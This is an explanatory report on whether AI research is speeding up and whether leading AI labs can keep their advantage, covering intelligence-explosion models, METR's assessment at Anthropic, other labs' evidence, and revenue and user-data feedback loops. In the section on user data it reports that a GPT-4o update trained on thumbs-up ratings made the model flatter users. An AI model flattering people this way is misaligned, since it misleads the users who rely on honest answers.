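To estimate how much more efficiently AI could learn, Davidson and Houlden compare it with the human brain. A person's brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in 30 years of learning. They assume that the first AI able to automate research would take $10^{28}$ operations to train, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement before it learns as efficiently as a person (they allow for anything from 100-fold to a million-fold). AI could also surpass the brain's efficiency, because people learn from little data, spend much of their lives on things unrelated to their work, and can share what they know only by talking or writing. Davidson and Houlden guess that this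 leaves room for another 4 to 10 factors of ten.

The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or about 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. Much of this is guesswork, and the gains would be far larger than the biggest Epoch had found, a 100-fold increase over three years.

Progress would slow well before software reached its limit. In Davidson and Houlden's model, $r$ falls steadily from its starting value to zero as software approaches that limit. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last, and a follower on the same path starts to catch up.

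Another illustration applies their model to two identical labs six months apart, using their median values for the speed-up, $p$ and the distance to the ceiling. It expresses the leader's advantage as the time that the same software progress would have taken at the old pace.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's advantage if $r$ starts at 1.2 | If $r$ starts at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
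| 6 | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 12 | 2.2 years | 11 months |
| 18 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 24 | 5 months | 4 months |

The lead grows until the follower automates its own research, then shrinks, and within two years it is smaller than it was at the start. If $r$ starts at 1.2, the leader could at the peak run about 160,000 times as many equally good researchers on the same chips, although this figure counts improvements in quality as extra copies. Because software accounts for only about half of AI progress, the same advantage equals about two years of overall progress at recent rates.

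The burst lasts much longer if the follower has fewer chips. With a tenth of the leader's compute and no copying, after 24 months the follower would be more than four years of software progress behind, instead of five months behind. The ceiling would eventually let it catch up, but by then the leader would have had years to turn its better software into weapons, factories or more chips. A short burst could also have lasting effects if the leader used it to sabotage its followers' research or cut off their chip supply.

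Some parts of the software may hit a ceiling much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If it already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. AI may be especially good at speeding up such code, because it is easy to check whether code has become faster. Progress could therefore surge briefly, until the remaining problems are ones on which AI helps less. A follower that saw the leader pull ahead for a few months would have trouble telling such a surge from the start of an explosion.

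### Why experts still disagree

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together researchers from AI companies, government, universities and other groups to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell mostly into two camps. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

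The participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. In two of them, AI takes over more and more of the research, and progress explodes in one and fizzles out in the other, much as it does with $r$ above or below 1. In a third, AI never automates some tasks, and those tasks limit the pace. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, research would be only five times as fast. In the last, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so people stay central even if research moves very quickly.

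The last two pictures are better for followers than the first. As long as the leader needs people, those people can leave and take its secrets with them, and the leader can't expand its research staff simply by running more copies of a model.

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other side. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while others saw a problem with the tools that would soon be fixed. When AI automates more research tasks, one side expects the rest to follow, while the other thinks the easy tasks are going first. Their workshop took place before most of the 2026 evidence on research speed-ups inside AI companies, but that evidence still comes from labs where people do part of the work.

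Even if people agreed that AI could replace human researchers, they would still disagree about how much faster progress would become. In a forecasting study by METR (2025), AI experts thought that progress would more likely than not accelerate threefold if such a consensus formed. Some superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predictions, were much more sceptical.

The workshop's participants also disagreed about how much a lead in AI research would help in other fields. Some found it obvious that AI able to do AI research would soon be good at most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, before it could design materials or run a factory. If the second group is right, a leader could be years ahead in AI research but still have only a small advantage in industry and weapons, and its rivals would have longer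 to respond.

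## Is AI research already speeding up, and only for the leader?

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. After eleven weeks at the company, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought the main reason was that AI was doing research. Anthropic's lead should now be growing if no other company has sped up, but rivals could keep pace if they have sped up as much.

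### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news account of METR's assessment, reports that a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free to analyse data.

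METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It dated each unreleased model to the day when most Anthropic employees could use it.

Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and the best models already correctly answer most of the questions in many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

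When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Both concern how to measure Anthropic's progress, so the lower factor is poor evidence that other labs have sped up less.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. If so, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the estimate by Lifland and colleagues. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting that it could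 do so soon.

The public cannot check how METR arrived at the 80%, because Anthropic redacted the details of algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot see the evidence for that conclusion either.

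### A jump or a faster pace?

Part of the measured acceleration could come from the jump at Claude Mythos Preview rather than a lasting change in pace. A single jump would leave followers a fixed distance behind, but a lasting increase in pace would keep widening the gap.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), acknowledges that public models alone fit the first explanation, a single jump at Mythos with progress otherwise continuing at the same rate as before. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they kept improving quickly after the jump.

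Both explanations could also be partly right. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the data quite well. On that reading, Anthropic has sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure, and part of the year's gain came from moving to a larger type of model.

An earlier test shows that progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. On three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

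Epoch cautioned that several curves fitted the individual measures well, so it could not determine the growth rate precisely. It also struggled to isolate a cause, because within the same few months developers had started using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer. But coding agents are unlikely to have caused the acceleration, because they were still weak when reasoning models first appeared in 2024.

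### From faster engineers to faster progress

Estimates of how much AI was helping in early 2026 were much lower. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

The gain shrinks at each step. Engineering is only part of research labour, so making it 1.6 times as fast might be worth about as much as making all research staff 1.4 times as fast. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, and the other, compute for experiments, has not grown any faster. With the exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's model of software progress, algorithms then improve $1.4^{0.55} \approx 1.2$ times as fast. If algorithms account for 70% of AI progress and the rest continues at its old pace, the overall factor is

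$$0.7 \times 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.14$$

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, runs this calculation in reverse in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She asks how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled. If algorithms account for a share $a$ of normal progress and nothing else speeds up, they must improve $1 + 1/a$ times as fast as before. For shares between a half and two thirds, that is 2.5 to 3 times, the range she considers reasonable. She widens it to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

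Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, so labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or about 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. A factor of 10 means each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is worth more than giving each of them nine extra colleagues.

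She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to her figure. But people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Output counts can also mislead. Anthropic reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

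Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely. A fourfold gain here means that AI helps as much as if every employee did four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. If Redwood was right about Mythos and Cotra is right about October, the help from AI more than doubled within months. Alternatively, Cotra's estimate may be too high, as it would be if much of Anthropic's acceleration came from something other than AI labour.

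### Anthropic's threshold and Cotra's extrapolation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold. Its capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more compute or other inputs.

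In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which considered the earlier date of 15 July, METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

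Anthropic's public and private estimates in August differed slightly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Its private central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

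Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on the comparison period. The threshold requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate of progress, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic's historical rate might have been unusually slow. A factor of 1.9 against a slow period could be well below 2 against the fastest one. The exact crossing date matters little to rivals, though, because progress 1.7 times as fast would widen a private lead almost as much.

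Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. She had not seen the unredacted report, and she considers figures substantially above or below her factor of 10 plausible. The extrapolation also assumes that AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and the estimates of $r$ don't settle whether it does.

The public data do not yet show compounding. They fit a single change of pace in late 2025, with roughly steady progress before and after. Sceptics can take only limited comfort from this. Cotra argues that if ideas are getting harder to find, Anthropic could hold a steady, doubled pace only with more and more help from AI. Compounding would appear as a further rise in the pace, and a year of noisy scores is too little data to rule out such a rise.

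### The evidence from other labs

OpenAI has published data on how well 13 of its models trained since GPT-3.5 predicted a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase after pretraining alone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses the results. The error (log-perplexity, where lower is better) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the new rate, OpenAI makes as much progress on this measure in seven months as it used to make in four years.

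This makes it unlikely that Anthropic is the only lab speeding up, but it does not show that the general capabilities of OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. The test uses one kind of text, and larger training runs or better data could lower the error, as could AI doing research. Nobody has published a breakdown for OpenAI like METR's 80%.

OpenAI's staff use AI a great deal. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company believed that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", though probably by less than the increases in coding and experiments suggested. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*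 (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that agents do three days of work for every day that its human researchers do. Even so, agents could raise overall progress only modestly if most of their work is less important than what people do.

At Google the evidence is mostly indirect. Greenblatt thought it possible that most people at Google DeepMind were using Anthropic's models as part of a deal over computing power, which could make their speed-up substantially larger. If so, Anthropic was selling part of its own advantage to a rival. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths implied by extrapolating from benchmarks. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. AI may therefore be much less useful in messy research than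 its index scores suggest, and this could apply to Anthropic as well.

For Chinese labs, the available evidence is the performance of their models. As of mid-2026, Z.ai was gaining about 16 index points a year and Moonshot about 14, close to the pace of the whole frontier since 2024. Neither rate suggests a recent doubling, but both are averages over a period that began before 2026, so they might not show a speed-up in its last few months.

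### Shared, delayed or private?

The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that each lab may get the same speed-up at a different time. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Since each lab sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration might be a late version of OpenAI's, caused by large-scale reinforcement learning rather than by AI doing research.

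This would explain why Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, and it fits METR's view that other factors contributed at first. It conflicts with METR's judgement that AI explains most of the acceleration now, but METR's reasons are redacted. OpenAI's pretraining figures are harder to explain this way, because reasoning training comes after pretraining and so cannot directly have caused the change that began in February 2026. Whatever the cause, OpenAI seems to have had a second acceleration.

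The possibilities would affect followers very differently. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, both gain 15 index points a year, and the leader's pace then doubles. The table shows how many points behind the follower would be, with the time lag in brackets.

| The follower's speed-up | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's, at once | 7.5 points (3 months) | 7.5 points (3 months) | 7.5 points (3 months) |
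| Same as the leader's, a year later | 15 points (6 months) | 22.5 points (9 months) | 22.5 points (9 months) |
| Half as large, at once | 11 points (4.5 months) | 15 points (6 months) | 22.5 points (9 months) |
| None | 15 points (6 months) | 22.5 points (9 months) | 37.5 points (15 months) |

If the whole industry speeds up together, the capability gap between the leader and its followers stays the same, but the followers' lag soon shrinks to only three months. If the speed-up reaches followers a year late, the gap grows for a year and then stays constant. If the speed-up depends on having a lot of compute, poorer labs get a smaller one and the gap keeps growing, though their lag in months shrinks at first. If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows for as long as the speed-up lasts.

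During the first year, nobody can tell whether a speed-up will stay private to the leader or reach followers a year later, because both cases produce the same measurements. Anthropic's pace changed around October 2025, so measurements from 2026 fall almost entirely within that first year. They can still give some evidence of whether followers have sped up at all so far.

A follower that started six months behind and got no speed-up would have been about seven and a half months behind by July 2026, but Kimi K3 was only 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch index at that time. This is weak evidence against a speed-up that only the leader gets. The measurement left out Mythos Preview, which had no official score. Anthropic was also behind OpenAI when its pace changed, so part of its faster progress went to catching up with OpenAI and did not extend the American lead over China.

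The case against a speed-up limited to one lab is stronger among the leading American labs. OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, its staff rely heavily on agents, and its best public model was close behind Anthropic's in November. It is unclear whether OpenAI sped up at the same time as Anthropic or a few months later, because the two dates, October and February, come from different measures, one of finished models and one of pretraining alone.

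The effects of compute and private access are also hard to separate, because the labs with the most compute also have the best in-house models. METR's finding about training compute rules out only one compute explanation, that Anthropic sped up because its training runs grew faster. But a lab also needs chips to run its AI researchers and their experiments. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their own AI as outsiders do. A small follower with access to the same model could therefore get much less research out of it.

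Followers can already buy much of the AI help that a leader's staff get. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models, whose research skills are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Any lab that can use those models benefits, and a Chinese lab without reliable access to them can still use the best open-weight models.

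How much the leader gains from private access depends on how far its in-house models are ahead of the public ones. dprkay's replotting shows two dates when Anthropic's staff got a new internal model and the public got one that scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points lower, a difference of about three weeks at Anthropic's current pace. The unreleased model that appeared in November is reportedly much further ahead of Fable 5.2. If Anthropic keeps it in-house for several months, its researchers will be working with much better AI than anything its rivals can buy.

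## Do revenue and user data add to the leader's advantage?

A leader that keeps its best model in-house can still sell its second-best. Those sales create two feedback loops, in which revenue pays for more compute and user data helps improve the next model.

The revenue loop widens a lead only if twice the compute brings in more than twice the revenue, or if the follower cannot raise money elsewhere. Suppose the leader earns twice as much as its follower and buys twice as much compute. If that compute brings in twice the revenue, both companies grow at the same rate and the leader stays twice as large.

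### From better models to revenue

Revenue has responded quickly to better models. According to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. One explanation they consider is that coding agents became useful for much more work around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

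Customers can leave just as quickly. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to a rough patch in the relative quality of Anthropic's models, when people disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the same quarter as demand for its newer models picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's in both the second and third quarters, so its relative lead did not grow.

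### From revenue to compute

Anthropic's revenue now more than covers its compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on Anthropic's prospectus, calculates that it spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figure rose to almost 60 cents in the third quarter, partly because Anthropic bought compute at short notice, which costs significantly more than long-term contracts.

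Only some of this compute improves the models, since the rest serves customers. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's projected $9.7 billion in 2025 spending to compute for training and about $2.7 billion to running models.

The 2026 figures also show that a company can buy far more compute than its revenue would pay for.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $17 billion | $10 billion |
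| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Compute spending | Almost $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate | About $50 billion planned for 2026 |
| Largest funding in 2026 | $119.5 billion in November | $122 billion in March |

The figures for losses come from Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026), and those for planned compute spending come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives Anthropic's total from going public, and *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026) gives the figure for OpenAI's March funding round.

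OpenAI earns much less than Anthropic but plans to spend at least as much on compute. It expects revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and will burn through another $45 billion in cash. Even Anthropic has relied mostly on outside money. Financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, 28 times the cash its operations generated.

### Borrowing against future revenue

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines one large project to see whether lenders will finance compute that a lab cannot yet afford. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, and lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

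Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are sold, guarantees most of the debt in case Anthropic stops paying. Investors covered by the guarantee, who are also repaid first, accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the loan, while others lent $4.5 billion without it at 8.5%. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres, and Google agreed to cover part of the losses if the data centres' tenant, which supplies Anthropic, fails to pay its rent.

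Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Investors made these commitments while Anthropic was still smaller than OpenAI, which weakens the argument that revenue secures a leader's position, although one company's success doesn't prove that every lab could borrow like this. The lenders and Broadcom plan to finance many more such projects for leading labs, including OpenAI.

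The case also shows how slow this loop can be. The chips arrive in about 16 batches over just over a year, and lenders expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027, some 20 months after Anthropic announced the plan. By then, followers will probably have matched the models that helped secure the loans. A leader can get compute sooner by renting existing chips, but it has to outbid everyone else who wants them.

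The leading labs may eventually not be able to get enough chips to keep growing so quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only while others hold a large share of the world's AI compute. Once the leading labs use most of it, their growth will depend on total chip production. More revenue would then help a leader mainly by letting it take chips away from its rivals.

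### Rich parents and investors

Google's AI division does not need to earn its own computing budget because its parent company's other businesses can pay for it. Epoch AI estimates that the division had roughly as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, while Anthropic almost certainly had much less. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026, so having the most compute did not determine who earned the most. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", particularly because Google planned to raise another $80 billion for its AI build-out.

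Elon Musk's xAI also has a rich parent, SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But even the biggest technology companies have limited funds. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June projection that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Investing still more would then require borrowing, selling shares or using savings.

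Smaller and Chinese developers are in a much weaker position. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The revenue loop therefore gives the United States a bigger advantage than it gives any one American company, though investors or the Chinese government could make up some of the gap. Export controls also limit how many of the best chips Chinese firms can buy, however much money they have.

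### Falling prices

A leader has to keep improving to earn a premium, because the price of any fixed level of capability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 with the best model today would cost about $28 in six months and $8 in a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year. Followers' cheaper models contribute to the decline, as do better software and chips.

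Total revenue has kept growing despite falling prices, as customers buy more AI or move to newer, more capable models. The leader's costs fall too. But competition reduces what the leader earns. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had.

Many customers also do not need the best model for most of their work. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. If companies use the leader's model only for their hardest problems, its revenue will depend on how valuable those problems are. That revenue could be large if the leader's AI can design drugs or run large engineering projects that other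 models can't, but much smaller if it mainly writes slightly better code.

### A downturn

The loop also depends on investors believing that revenue will keep growing. That belief weakened in the autumn of 2026. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), from the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., reports that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports the Bank's warning that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble at one company could spread more easily to others. Anthropic's arrangement fits that description because Google guarantees the rent for buildings that will house Google's own chips.

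OpenAI's revenue also disappointed. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

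A downturn slows the loop for everyone, but it can increase the leader's relative advantage if followers depend more on outside money than the leader does. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $1.8 to $2 trillion that *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) had described as likely. It still raised a record amount. Its shares rose on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI, meanwhile, was struggling to close a $20 billion round and expected to burn $40 billion more in 2027.

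Anthropic has taken on risks to stay ahead. It has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel about $441 billion of them, which equals six and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over many years and will be easy to afford if revenue keeps growing. But if a rival's model wins over its customers, Anthropic will still have to pay for the compute it ordered when it was the leader.

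### When does user data give a lasting edge?

Users' data can help a company without giving it a lasting advantage. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish two ways a company can learn from this data in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023). In across-user learning, data from one customer improves the product for others. A navigation app, for example, can use one driver's speed to warn other drivers about a traffic jam, so a new user benefits from joining the app with the most drivers. In within-user learning, the product improves only for the person who supplied the data. This gives existing users a reason to stay but does not improve the product for someone choosing it for the first time.

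The edge also depends on how much more data improves the product. Hagiu and Wright's earlier article *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020) gives the example of a smart thermostat, which needs only a few days to learn when a household wants the heating on, so a rival can collect that much data almost at once.

Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp explain in *A Model of the Data Economy* (2021) why data can produce increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. In their model, companies collect data as a by-product of selling things and use it to make better predictions. A young company can get into a feedback loop in which better predictions increase its sales and the extra sales give it more data. Eventually its predictions become so good that more data barely improves them.

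A simple formula from statistics shows the effect:

$$\text{prediction error} = \frac{v}{n} + u$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, $v$ is how noisy each one is, and $u$ is the error that no amount of data can remove. If $v$ is 100 and $u$ is 1, a follower with 100 observations has an error of 2, and a leader with 200 has an error of 1.5. If both collect a hundred times as much data, their errors fall to 1.01 and 1.005. The leader still has twice as much data, but the gap between their errors has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.005.

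User data can sustain a lead only if it improves the product for other users, rivals cannot collect or create equally good data, and additional data continues to be useful.

### Do AI products meet these conditions?

Coding tools are a good example of across-user learning. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the code editor Cursor trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. All of Cursor's users could benefit from this improvement. But Cursor was then a much smaller company than OpenAI or Google, so this also shows that a follower with many users in one niche can get better data for that niche than the overall leader.

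An AI assistant's memory of a person's projects and preferences is mostly within-user learning. It makes switching inconvenient, though a user could ask the old assistant to write down what it has stored, then give those notes to a new one.

Users are also unreliable judges of quality. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which probably helped make the model flatter people too much. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

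An AI company's highest-paying customers may provide the least training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told business customers that their data is not used for training by default. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount of text its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and OpenAI's president said in November that the company now gets most of its revenue from businesses. Both companies can still learn from these customers' complaints and usage statistics, but they cannot freely use their conversations.

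Rivals can replace data they lack by distilling the leader's models, buying transcripts from its customers, or paying experts to write examples. For mathematics and much of programming, they can generate problems and have a computer check the answers, which requires no users. A record of how thousands of employees handle an unusual business process is much harder to replace, because the right way to handle it may depend on facts that only their company knows.

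The history of the two largest labs is probably the best evidence on diminishing returns to user data. ChatGPT had far more users than Claude, and for longer, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue and was strongest in coding. Anthropic was evidently able to overcome any edge OpenAI gained from hundreds of millions of ordinary conversations. Data from programmers may have helped Anthropic keep its lead in coding for a while, but OpenAI caught up within months.

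The strongest argument for the data loop is that AI keeps moving into new kinds of work. If only the leader's model can manage a month-long engineering project, only the leader will see how such projects go wrong, and it will learn quickly from its first few thousand projects while its followers have none. This advantage would end once followers' models could attempt the same work, unless the leader's early data helped it reach the next kind of work sooner. On present evidence, the data loop is weak for general-purpose models and moderate in specialised fields where the records are private and hard to imitate.

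### Concentration and the incentive to catch up

Economies of scale could still leave the market with very few companies. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, 2024) describes the industry as fiercely competitive but tending strongly towards concentration. Training a frontier model costs a huge amount, while serving one more customer costs little. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each of them, and one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The same model can also write code, answer legal questions and run a call centre, so a company that succeeds in one market can enter others cheaply. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip towards a single winner, and that companies that own chips, clouds and models could use their control of one to gain an advantage in another.

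In 2026, the market is concentrated, but no single company has taken it over. You and Bye think OpenAI and Anthropic probably make up most of the frontier market, and every other dedicated model developer had a revenue run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Google is a third strong competitor, with enough money of its own to keep competing. A market with three large American companies and few others would make it harder for a newcomer to catch up, but it would not make any one of the three dominant.

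In economic theory, companies behind the leader might try harder because they have more to gain from a breakthrough. Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) compares a monopolist with a challenger when nobody knows who will make the next breakthrough. If the monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its current product and a much better one would earn $12 billion, inventing it adds only $2 billion to the monopolist's annual profits. A challenger who invents it and takes over the market gains the full $12 billion. Josh Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997) found evidence of this pattern in the disk drive industry from 1971 to 1988, when companies behind the leader innovated more.

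The result can reverse if the challenger would share the market instead of taking it over, as Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) shows. Suppose each company would earn $4 billion after a challenger's breakthrough. The monopolist would lose $6 billion and the challenger would gain only $4 billion, so the monopolist has more reason to invest. A follower that is too far behind may also give up, because it would spend heavily and probably still lose. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a small lead can make a rival quit if it cannot leapfrog the leader.

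Reinganum's reason for a leader to hold back is weak in AI, because the leader has no monopoly profits to protect and already replaces its own models every few months to keep rivals from doing so. But the followers have plenty to gain, since customers switch quickly to a better model. OpenAI's willingness to lose tens of billions of dollars a year suggests that it still expects to win customers back. That willingness could fade if investors lost patience or if Anthropic's models pulled so far ahead that more spending looked hopeless.

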